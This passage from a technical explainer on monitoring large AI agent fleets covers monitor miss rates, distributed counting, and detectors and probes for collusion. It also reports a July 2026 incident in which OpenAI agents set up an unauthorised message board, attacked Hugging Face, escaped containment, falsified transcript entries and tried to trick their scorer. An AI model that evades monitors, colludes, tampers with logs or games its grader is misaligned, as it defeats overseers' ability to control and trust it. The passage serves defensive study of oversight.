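(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

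*q* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 tests with no misses, the true miss rate could still be 10%. To show that it is no more than 1%, the operator needs 300 tests without a miss. Ten misses in 100 tests are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

Testing a large model as a monitor on 300 planted trajectories costs about $60. Testing reviewers on 300 alerts takes 50 hours, spread over more than five weeks at eight alerts a day. The planted alerts may also keep reviewers more attentive by showing them a convincing case every day instead of once a week. If so, the measured recall holds only while the tests continue.

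The limit of 3/*n* applies only to harm that resembles the test cases. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to check a coding agent's actions before they run, and tests of that classifier show how much the results depend on the choice of cases.

| Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks planted in real coding runs | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
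| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Clean-up and restart tasks with unclear instructions | 81% |

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives the 17% as Anthropic's figure, along with a false positive rate of 0.4% on real traffic. The 81% comes from a stress test described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. In that test, another Claude model labelled the actions and people verified the labels. Some of the actions never reached the last stage of checking, which missed 70% of the harmful actions that did reach it. The tests also used different versions of the system, so the difference in test cases doesn't fully explain the gap between 17% and 81%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

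The 7% is the result after Anthropic strengthened the classifier using some of the successful attacks planted by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Operators should likewise keep some cases from whoever tunes the monitor, and rerun the old cases after every change.

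The operator needs the random sample to estimate how often real harm occurs, because planted cases can't measure that. The same 3/*n* limit applies. If the monitor read a random 1% of the example fleet's runs for a year and found nothing, the true rate could still be one harmful run in 17,500, or 300 a year, even if the monitor never missed one.

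## Watching interactions across the whole network

Suppose the company behind the example fleet lets its agents open customer records to answer questions, with an assumed daily limit of 500 records for each agent and 320,000 for the whole fleet. A fleet total above that limit would suggest that someone is copying the database. One day, an outsider posing as thousands of customers asks ordinary questions, and each of the 1,000 agents opens 350 records. The fleet opens 350,000 records in total, 30,000 over its limit, but a monitor that reads each trajectory separately would not flag anything, because every agent stays within its own limit and gives sensible answers.

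The operator would do better to track the total itself than to lower each agent's limit to 320. The lower limit would keep the total within bounds, but it would also stop a busy agent on a day when most of the others were idle.

### Tracking a total with few messages

If each agent's harness sent a central coordinator a message for every record, the coordinator would receive 320,000 messages before the fleet reached its limit. If the coordinator instead requested each harness's count once an hour, it would receive only 24,000 replies a day, but it might detect an hour late that the fleet had exceeded the limit.

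*Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, 2008) describes a protocol that needs fewer messages and raises the alarm before the total reaches the limit. Distributed functional monitoring means tracking a quantity that depends on data held in many places, with as little communication as possible. In this protocol, each harness reports records in batches, which shrink as the total nears the limit.

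| Round | Records per message | Messages from agents | Reported by the end of the round | Unreported, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 1,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 1,000 | 240,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 1,000 | 280,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 310,000 | 10,000 |

In round 1, a harness sends a message each time its agent has opened another 160 records, which is half of an equal share of the limit. After 1,000 messages, the coordinator has counted 160,000 records. Each agent may have opened up to 159 more that its harness hasn't reported, so the true total is still below 320,000. The coordinator then starts round 2, in which each harness reports every 80 records. When round 5 ends, the coordinator raises the alarm, and the true total is at least 310,000 but less than 320,000.

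The agents' harnesses send 5,000 messages, and the coordinator sends 4,000 to start the later rounds. With *k* agents and *r* rounds, the number of messages is

*k*(2*r* − 1)

and the alarm comes within 1/2<sup>*r*</sup> of the limit. The 9,000 messages are about 3% of what reporting every record would take. A limit ten times as high would need no more messages for the same relative precision, and halving the uncertainty costs one more round, or 2,000 messages. It also makes no difference whether all agents open records at the same rate or a few open most of them. The guarantee does assume that every message arrives promptly, so the harnesses should number their messages to reveal any losses.

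An operator may want a running total on a screen instead of a single alarm. Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer (2025), in *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting*, show that random reporting makes this much cheaper. With fixed rules for when to report, the number of messages grows with *k*, while with random reporting it grows with √*k*, which is only about 32 for 1,000 agents. (This holds when the required precision is about 3% or finer.)

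An older random protocol fails if an attacker can see the displayed total. After each report, the coordinator adds an allowance for events that the agent probably hasn't reported yet. The attacker sends work to one agent until the total changes, then moves on to the next, so the allowance counts events that never happen and the total becomes too high. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by making every event at any agent equally likely to trigger a report and adding the same amount for each report.

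### Why counting is easier than understanding

The protocol works because each record an agent opens uses the same amount of the limit whatever the other agents do, so the coordinator can divide what is left into equal shares. If the rule instead limited the number of different customers affected, adding the agents' counts would count a customer twice when two agents opened that customer's record. At a 5% margin, the bounds that Cormode and colleagues give for counting different customers are about 90 times as high as those for counting records, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

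Checking sites separately can miss a condition that depends on their combined values, even when the formula is short. In *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (2012), Cormode gives the example of two sites that must raise an alarm if 6*N* − *N*² is greater than 1, where *N* is the average of their values. If one site has the value 0 and the other has 6, the formula gives 0 for each, so separate checks raise no alarm. But their average is 3, for which the formula gives 9.

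Methods exist for many numerical formulas of this kind, but the meaning of a message can't be averaged like a number. In the phishing case, approving a sender and releasing quarantined mail are each routine, so a monitor has to see the relevant messages together to recognise the harm.

### How the search grows

The example fleet has 499,500 possible pairs of agents and about 166 million possible groups of three. A fleet of *n* agents can form 2<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* − 1 groups of two or more. Ten agents can form 1,013 such groups, and for 1,000 agents the number of groups has 302 digits.

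A single model can't read everything together either. The fleet produces two million tokens a minute, so a model with an assumed context window of a million tokens could hold only 30 seconds of the fleet's output. Reading the text of every pair of agents together would mean reading each agent's text 999 times. At the earlier price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $2.9 million a day, and reading every group of three would cost about $1.4 billion a day.

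False alarms also grow with the number of comparisons. A test that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless pairs would raise about 500 false alarms each time it checked every pair. To stay within the 32 alerts a day in the previous section's plan, a daily check could wrongly flag at most one pair in 15,600.

Operators can cut the search down in several ways, each of which leaves something out.

| Method | What is left to read | What it can miss |
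|---|---|---|
| Follow only the links that agents use | 4,000 pairs, at eight partners each | Agents that coordinate through an outside website or by timing their actions |
| Keep a sliding window of one hour | 240,000 tokens for each pair | An instruction that an agent saved to memory last week |
| Summarise each agent in 500 tokens an hour | 500,000 tokens for the whole fleet | A short instruction that the summary omits |
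| Compare each group with its usual behaviour | Groups whose behaviour has changed | Harm that was already there, or that grew slowly |

Even if the monitor only follows links between agents, reading their full text costs too much. With eight partners per agent, a model would read each agent's text eight times, which would cost about $23,000 a day, more than the $20,700 it costs to run the agents. Using summaries is far cheaper. If the operator already pays a model to read every run, writing the summaries adds about $60 a day and reading them together adds $12. When the summaries show signs of a problem, the monitor can fetch the full text for the agents involved.

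Another shortcut is to score each agent separately and test only groups made up of the highest scorers. With suitable statistics, this reduces the number of groups to 1,000. But it misses harm like that in the customer-records example, where no agent stands out.

### Where to put the monitors

In a centralised design, a single monitor receives every agent's records. In a hierarchical design, monitors for separate teams send summaries to a top-level monitor, and in a decentralised design, monitors exchange information directly with their neighbours. The table assumes teams of 50 agents for the hierarchical design and eight neighbours per agent for the decentralised one. Summaries go out once a minute.

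| Design | Messages a day | Delay in combining information | If one monitor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 1.44 million, all to one place | One trip, plus any queue | All monitoring stops |
| Hierarchical | 1.44 million to the team monitors, 28,800 to the top | Up to a minute more between teams | One team goes unwatched, or checks between teams stop |
| Decentralised | 11.5 million between neighbours | At least four minutes to reach every monitor | The other monitors continue |

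The decentralised design has no single point of failure, but it sends the most messages, and no monitor immediately has data on the whole network. The hierarchy is a reasonable compromise if agents that work together share a monitor. With 20 teams of 50, the team monitors can compare 24,500 pairs of agents directly. The other 475,000 pairs, 95% of the total, cross team boundaries, so the top monitor can compare them only through summaries. Team boundaries don't prevent the top monitor from computing totals. If each team monitor counts its own agents' records, the top monitor can run the five-round protocol with 20 participants and 180 messages.

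Algithami's system for networks of learning programs spreads the work over several servers. To look for collusion, it measures how much each agent's recent actions reveal about every other agent's, and raises an alarm if the highest value drifts upwards. In simulations with planted misbehaviour, it took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation of any kind, which would be over an hour in the example fleet. The system reduced harmful interactions in 96% of the test settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9%.

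Spreading the work doesn't automatically protect against failures. Algithami keeps each part of the record on *f* + 1 servers, requires a majority of them to respond, and claims this survives *f* crashes. But if *f* is 1, a majority of the two servers is both of them, so one crash stops access to that part. Surviving *f* crashes under this rule requires 2*f* + 1 servers.

### A test that follows data between agents

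Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested a monitor on five language-model agents that process orders for an online shop. In one case, the order agent sends a European customer's personal data to the shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. Each transfer passes when checked separately, the first because the data hasn't yet gone abroad and the second because the check has no information that the data came from Europe. Their system attaches the data's origin and route to it, so it can apply a rule to both transfers together.

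In the paper's test, 5,000 operations included 250 planted violations. The paper's system stopped 98.3% of them, a central gateway stopped 89.4%, and separate checks on each agent stopped 78.8%. The system's median response time was 127 milliseconds, compared with 340 for the gateway. But only the paper's system had information about the data's route, so the test shows the value of that information more clearly than the value of the design. The paper also reports a 99.7% success rate on 12,000 realistic traces, but that is a share of all traces, not of violations, and 37 violations got through. If only 5% of the traces contained a violation, the system stopped about 94% of the violations.

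The next table shows the delay from evaluating 25 fixed rules as the number of agents grew.

| Agents | Median delay | Slowest 1% took at least | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, with live models | 62 ms | 127 ms | 4.4 |
| 25, simulated | 95 ms | 178 ms | 6.4 |
| 50, simulated | 131 ms | 224 ms | 8.9 |

Pathak and Jain report a delay below 200 milliseconds at 50 agents, but that is the median, and the slowest checks took longer. The simulated agents produced records at a realistic rate without running language models, so the larger tests measure only the monitoring system. The cost rose from about $180 a month for five agents to $720 for 50. If cost and delay both kept rising in a straight line, 1,000 agents would cost about $12,000 a month and the median delay would be 1.6 seconds. These are rough estimates, since 1,000 agents is 20 times the size of the largest test.

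The system also looks for missing records by learning the usual sequence of events for each type of agent. It detected 92.3% of omissions, compared with 71% for a simpler method that only counted events. Most of the omissions it missed involved retries and fallbacks that hadn't occurred during training. An operator who changes the agents' software would therefore have to retrain the system, which took about 8,000 traces in this test.

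The test used only four known kinds of violation, and no attacker tried to get around the rules.

### Detectors that look for unusual agents

A graph-based detector represents each agent as a point and each communication link as a line. It then looks for points, lines or routes that differ from the rest. *SentinelAgent* (2025) looks for all three, which would suit the phishing case, where the route of the request matters more than any one message.

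*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes XG-Guard, a detector that works without labelled attacks. It converts each agent's answer, and each token in it, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A neural network then adds information from the other agents that agent communicates with. XG-Guard averages the results across the group to find the theme of the conversation, and gives a high score to any agent far from that theme. The operator can cut the links of the highest-scoring agents. Scoring single tokens helps because a summary of the whole answer can hide an attack that is only a few words long.

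The method assumes that most agents in a conversation are honest. If three of four agents colluded, the average would move towards them and the honest agent might look like the outlier.

A broad comparison suggests that detectors of this general kind aren't ready to monitor a large fleet without other checks. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 methods, including graph-based ones, on groups of agents solving puzzles modelled on escape rooms. The methods relied heavily on labelled examples, and their performance varied with the language model behind the agents. Errors that led to further errors were among the hardest to detect. Depending on the model, 7.7% to 30.4% of failures occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved, so checking only the final result would miss them. The failures in the benchmark were honest mistakes and occurred in about 20% of actions, whereas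 deliberate attacks would be rarer and better hidden.

*SAIGuard* (2026) compares its own detector with six others, including general graph methods adapted from other kinds of network. An operator who tries one of these detectors should measure its recall and cost on long trajectories from their own fleet.

### Detecting secret collusion

Agents can also agree on a harmful plan without writing it anywhere a monitor can read. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which agents began to collude without being instructed to. Only 2 of 229 colluding runs mentioned the coordination in the transcript. The researchers therefore ran a probe on each agent's activations and combined the scores for the group. In a blackjack game where agents signalled to each other about the cards, the best method for each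 of four models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. No way of combining the scores worked best on every task. The best one probably depends on how many agents collude and how clearly each one shows it, which the operator doesn't know beforehand.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) casts doubt on those scores. In the original training data, every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused, the published type of probe could not tell them from the colluders. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

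In the tests, groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision and then voted. In 57% of attempts to collude, no colluder publicly argued for the secret goal before the vote. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless discussions, the best monitor of public positions caught 5% of attempts, while a probe trained on agents' own decisions to join or refuse caught 45%. If one discussion in 10,000 involved collusion, even this probe would raise more than 200 false alarms for each attempt it caught.

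When Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the model, so that no instruction was present, their probes still distinguished those agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. This suggests that probes can detect more in the activations than the instruction to collude. However, the operator needs access to every agent's activations, and nobody has shown that the result holds for groups of hundreds of agents.

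A finding of no collusion also needs checking. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analysed a real incident and traced every unexplained zero in its results to a bug in its own software. Testing a group monitor on planted cases that involve several agents would show whether it works at all.

### Networks that cross company boundaries

When agents from different companies work together, each company holds only part of the record. In the first section's example, twenty agents raise their prices in step. If those agents belong to different sellers, each seller sees only its own increase. A buyer sees the final prices but not the messages that led to them.

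The companies first have to agree on a task identifier for all of them to record with each message. Mohsin and Rahman cite research in which an attack split between several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. The companies also need a shared key for hashing the messages they exchange, because the same email would produce a different hash under each company's own key.

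Access terms should cover who may request records, for what reason and how quickly the other company must answer. Retention periods also have to match. If one company deletes text after seven days and another after 30, an investigator who starts on day ten can read only one side of the conversation. The companies also have to agree on payment, since the company that searches its records may not be the one that benefits. A fixed fee per search would at least make the cost predictable. Ten companies would need 45 agreements to cover every pair. They would need only ten if each signed with one shared body, but that body would hold sensitive data or control access to it.

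Sharing totals is much easier to arrange. Ten companies could run the five-round protocol with 90 messages and reveal only rough counts, not customer data or agents' text. A company could still underreport events, so the agreement would need to let an auditor compare its reports with its records.

### Limiting connections instead of watching them

Some hidden communication is indistinguishable from ordinary activity, so an operator can't detect it by observation, however much it spends on monitoring. The operator can still make hidden communication harder by giving agents fewer ways to communicate. In *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, network layout is one of three factors that affect how much a group of colluding agents can change the outcome.

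Blocking a connection with a network rule costs almost nothing, while having a model read the text of two connected agents together costs $5.76 a day at the earlier price. If the operator divided the example fleet into 100 teams of ten and let only one agent in each team contact other teams, there would be 4,500 possible pairs within teams and 4,950 between the contact agents. The total, 9,450, is 98% lower than if every agent could contact every other.

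Restricting what agents can send also helps. An agent limited to 16 fixed replies can pass on at most four bits of information per reply, whatever code it uses, while free text can carry far more. This limit doesn't cover what the agent can signal through timing.

These limits make the agents less useful. Requests between teams take longer, and the contact agents may become overloaded. Fixed replies suit approvals and status reports but not discussions about how to debug a program. The operator can start by removing links that agents rarely use and keeping free text where the work needs it. The operator also has to block unofficial routes, because the agents in the July 2026 incident communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised.

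## Investigating an incident from the record

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tests in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them met on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages. By 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The system OpenAI now uses to monitor agents' reasoning was not running on these tests, and the company did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July. Investigators therefore had to work out afterwards what the agents had done and why.

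*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each the record of one agent's run, and 1.2 million message board entries. Most entries were fragments of files, which the agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post.

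### What the investigation cost

The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI for its models. That is about $300 per transcript, but it covered more than reading the transcripts. It also covered twelve separate searches through the full set, decoding files, tracing messages to their writers, working out when events had happened, and earlier analyses of smaller datasets.

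Semafor estimates that the transcripts are as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels. Assuming 100,000 words per novel, that is about 1.3 billion tokens. Reading them once would cost $1,300 at the earlier price of $1 per million tokens. The true amount may be several times higher, since Wijk and colleagues say that transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. Even so, a single reading would be a small part of the total cost.

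The $300 figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of investigating shorter runs. At that rate, investigating the example fleet's 14,400 daily trajectories would cost $4.3 million a day. Scaling the figure down by length wouldn't work either, because designing a search and finding out why it fails takes about as much effort for short transcripts as for long ones. At the fleet's 200,000 tokens each, 1,300 trajectories contain 260 million tokens, and searching them twelve times would cost about $3,100, excluding output. Staff time to check the results would probably cost more.

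Speed also mattered, because each visit was short. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million, and finally 400 million. Twelve passes through 1.3 billion tokens would take six and a half hours at the first rate and 39 minutes at the last.

### Choosing which transcripts to read

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts. OpenAI then added about 200 more, and supplied the full set of board entries late on the final day. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. In their first draft, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was.

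On the second visit, the investigators tested how much of the attack was covered by the transcripts OpenAI had selected as relevant to it. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the writers of only three of those were in the selected set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the attack activity.

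For the third visit, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the name of the board and found 1,196 transcripts. This was a better way to choose transcripts than searching for signs of intrusion, because it finds every agent that went to the board, not just those that behaved as the investigators already expected.

The investigators also used the wider set to correct mistakes. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of the agent that founded the board and of a successor that directed much of the work. Only on this visit did they discover that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries.

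They then repeated the test with another 100 random messages. A model found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the likely writer of six more. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice.) Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the set produced "well over 95%" of activity on the board. With one miss in 100, the true miss rate could be as high as about 4.7%, so the sample alone supports "over 95%" but not a much higher figure.

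Even when the right agent was in the set, its transcript could be incomplete. Some transcripts stopped early, and others lost a stretch of activity when the agent's container, the isolated environment it ran in, reset to an earlier state. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but that were no longer in its context. Allowing for these losses, the investigators think they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

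Other gaps are harder to measure:

- Agents also communicated in other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory, but the investigators did not check this carefully.
- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and saw none succeed, but they couldn't rule it out.
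- They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and none from the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Their copy of the board ran to 19 July, but the later messages fell outside the agreed dates.
- They couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. This ruled out replaying a step to see whether a different message would have changed the agent's decision.

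### Putting the events in order

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't recover those times within the limits of time and computing. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the rest. If an agent saw time *t*<sub>1</sub> at entry *a* and time *t*<sub>2</sub> at entry *b*, the estimated time of an entry *i* between them is

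*t* = *t*<sub>1</sub> + (*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>)(*i* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)

Suppose an agent saw that the time was 10:00 at entry 40 and 10:12 at entry 64. Entry 46 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 10:03. That estimate could be badly wrong if one command between entries 40 and 64 took ten minutes to run.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come close together, so the test mostly covered times that were easy to estimate. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and where the investigators had estimated the time, the estimate was right to within a few minutes.

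When agents copy each other quickly, an error of a few minutes can change the apparent order of events. Three agents seemed to have made a discovery before the agent that made it popular, and the investigators couldn't tell whether this was true or a timing error. One search result gave a date for a board member's action that was before the board existed.

### Checking the models that did the reading

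Three people couldn't read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. In each search, the model read every part of every transcript, listed the entries that matched a description, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked excerpts by hand where they could, but the agents' analyses came to well over a thousand pages.

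Wijk and colleagues call these agents "often unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a search for agents that had thought of warning a human, the model returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real. (None of those agents actually sent a warning.)

The definition used in a search could matter as much as the search's accuracy. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates using looser definitions were about 50%.

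GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they described. One failed to make clear that an agent had used a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating its own behaviour. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but aren't confident they would have noticed any. A model from another developer could have reread a sample, though that might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

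### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, covers a longer period and also describes what the company's staff did. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run that used Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises such missed signs. On 4 July, heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI preserved Artifactory's storage, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests three days later.

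OpenAI's report also shows how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account with the outside service.

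The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. A model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or other agents' transcripts for roughly 30%. But most agents had both motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

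The order of events is better evidence. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task before they attacked. By then they had less reason to steal answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different copy, though neither account establishes whether they do.

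The figures for impossible tasks are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever answered correctly. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve through the intended flaw. If they are right, models must have produced correct flags for at least 70 of those tasks in some other way. This is plausible, because OpenAI's scorer apparently didn't check how a flag was obtained.

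### The argument over access

OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could cover, and it could remove any non-public information from their report. It let them publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, though the private version of the report had over 100. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, and how well OpenAI investigated it.

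A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigators' report called these terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted outside investigators to have, by law if necessary, the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. Forlini adds that the report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents and lacks the code and other technical evidence that Hugging Face's post-mortem contains.

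Wijk and colleagues had addressed part of this criticism in their report. They say that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. But they stand by their claims and consider the exercise an "excellent precedent" because OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice to fill gaps.

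The narrow scope seems more serious than the redactions. The outside investigators could not examine why the early alerts had no effect, which other operators need to know.

### How well models find the responsible step

A model can find who wrote a message more easily than it can find the step that caused a failure, because it can search for the message's exact text. AgentForesight-7B, the small auditor from 2026 described earlier, named the right step in only 59.5% of failed runs.

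The success rate falls quickly when an incident involves several agents. If a model has that same chance of finding the decisive step in each of three trajectories, and the results are independent, it finds all three only 21% of the time. Better records may help more than a better model, as Shah and Kathrotia's test of transfer records suggested.

Tests like AgentForesight's also assume that each failed run has one decisive error. The July incident is hard to describe that way because agents often made the same discovery separately. According to OpenAI, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine meant to contain them, so stopping one might have made little difference.

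The agent that directed much of the work sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Its role was large, but naming it as the cause would leave out most of the coordination, so a map of which agents influenced which others is more useful for an incident like this.

### A procedure for the next incident

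The investigation suggests an order of work that an operator could follow with a fleet of any size.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Suspend deletion, then copy transcripts, shared files and server logs to storage that the agents can't reach. Note when each copy was made, and keep the model for controlled reruns if that is safe.
2. **Select the transcripts.** Start from something that every participant must have used, such as a shared folder or a stolen credential. Then draw 100 random events from another source, such as a server log, and count how many lead to a transcript in the set.
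3. **Put events in order.** Use times recorded by servers where possible. Mark every estimated time as an estimate, with its likely error.
4. **Search by machine.** Give each search one narrow question, and have the model return entry numbers so that a person can go straight to the original. Include some known cases to measure how many the search misses.
5. **Check samples by hand.** Read random entries that the search flagged and random entries that it passed over. At an assumed ten minutes each, 100 checks take about 17 hours.
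6. **State the gaps.** Say who chose the data, roughly what share is missing, which conclusions nobody checked, and what the company removed before publication.

Much of the difficulty in investigating the July case came from missing details that would have been cheap to record at the time. The table estimates what recording them would cost the example fleet, assuming 200 bytes per access log entry and 250 bytes per message board entry.

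| Measure taken beforehand | Problem in the July case | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own credentials for shared services, and log every use | Nobody could simply list the agents that had used the board | At most 288 MB a day |
| Record the time of every step | The investigators had to estimate when actions happened | 11.5 MB a day |
| Save each step outside the container at once | Resets erased an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity | Up to 0.46 GB a day |
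| Copy shared spaces daily to storage that the agents can't reach | OpenAI copied the board after agents had gained administrator rights | 5 GB per copy of 20 million entries |

Giving each agent its own credential would probably have saved the investigators the most work. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same Artifactory credential, which it withdrew in early July. With separate credentials, a single query of the access log could have produced the list of participants, which the investigators did not finish until their third visit. Recording the time of every step would probably have saved the next most work, because the investigators had to develop a method for estimating times on their second visit and substantially revise it on their third.

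The logging system also needs protection from the agents, because a tamper-evident log can't correct an entry that was false when it was written. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Companies can also settle the terms of outside access before an incident. A standing agreement could specify the data, processing speed and redaction rules. The July investigators negotiated much of this during the investigation, and published four weeks after they began. METR called on AI companies in July to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
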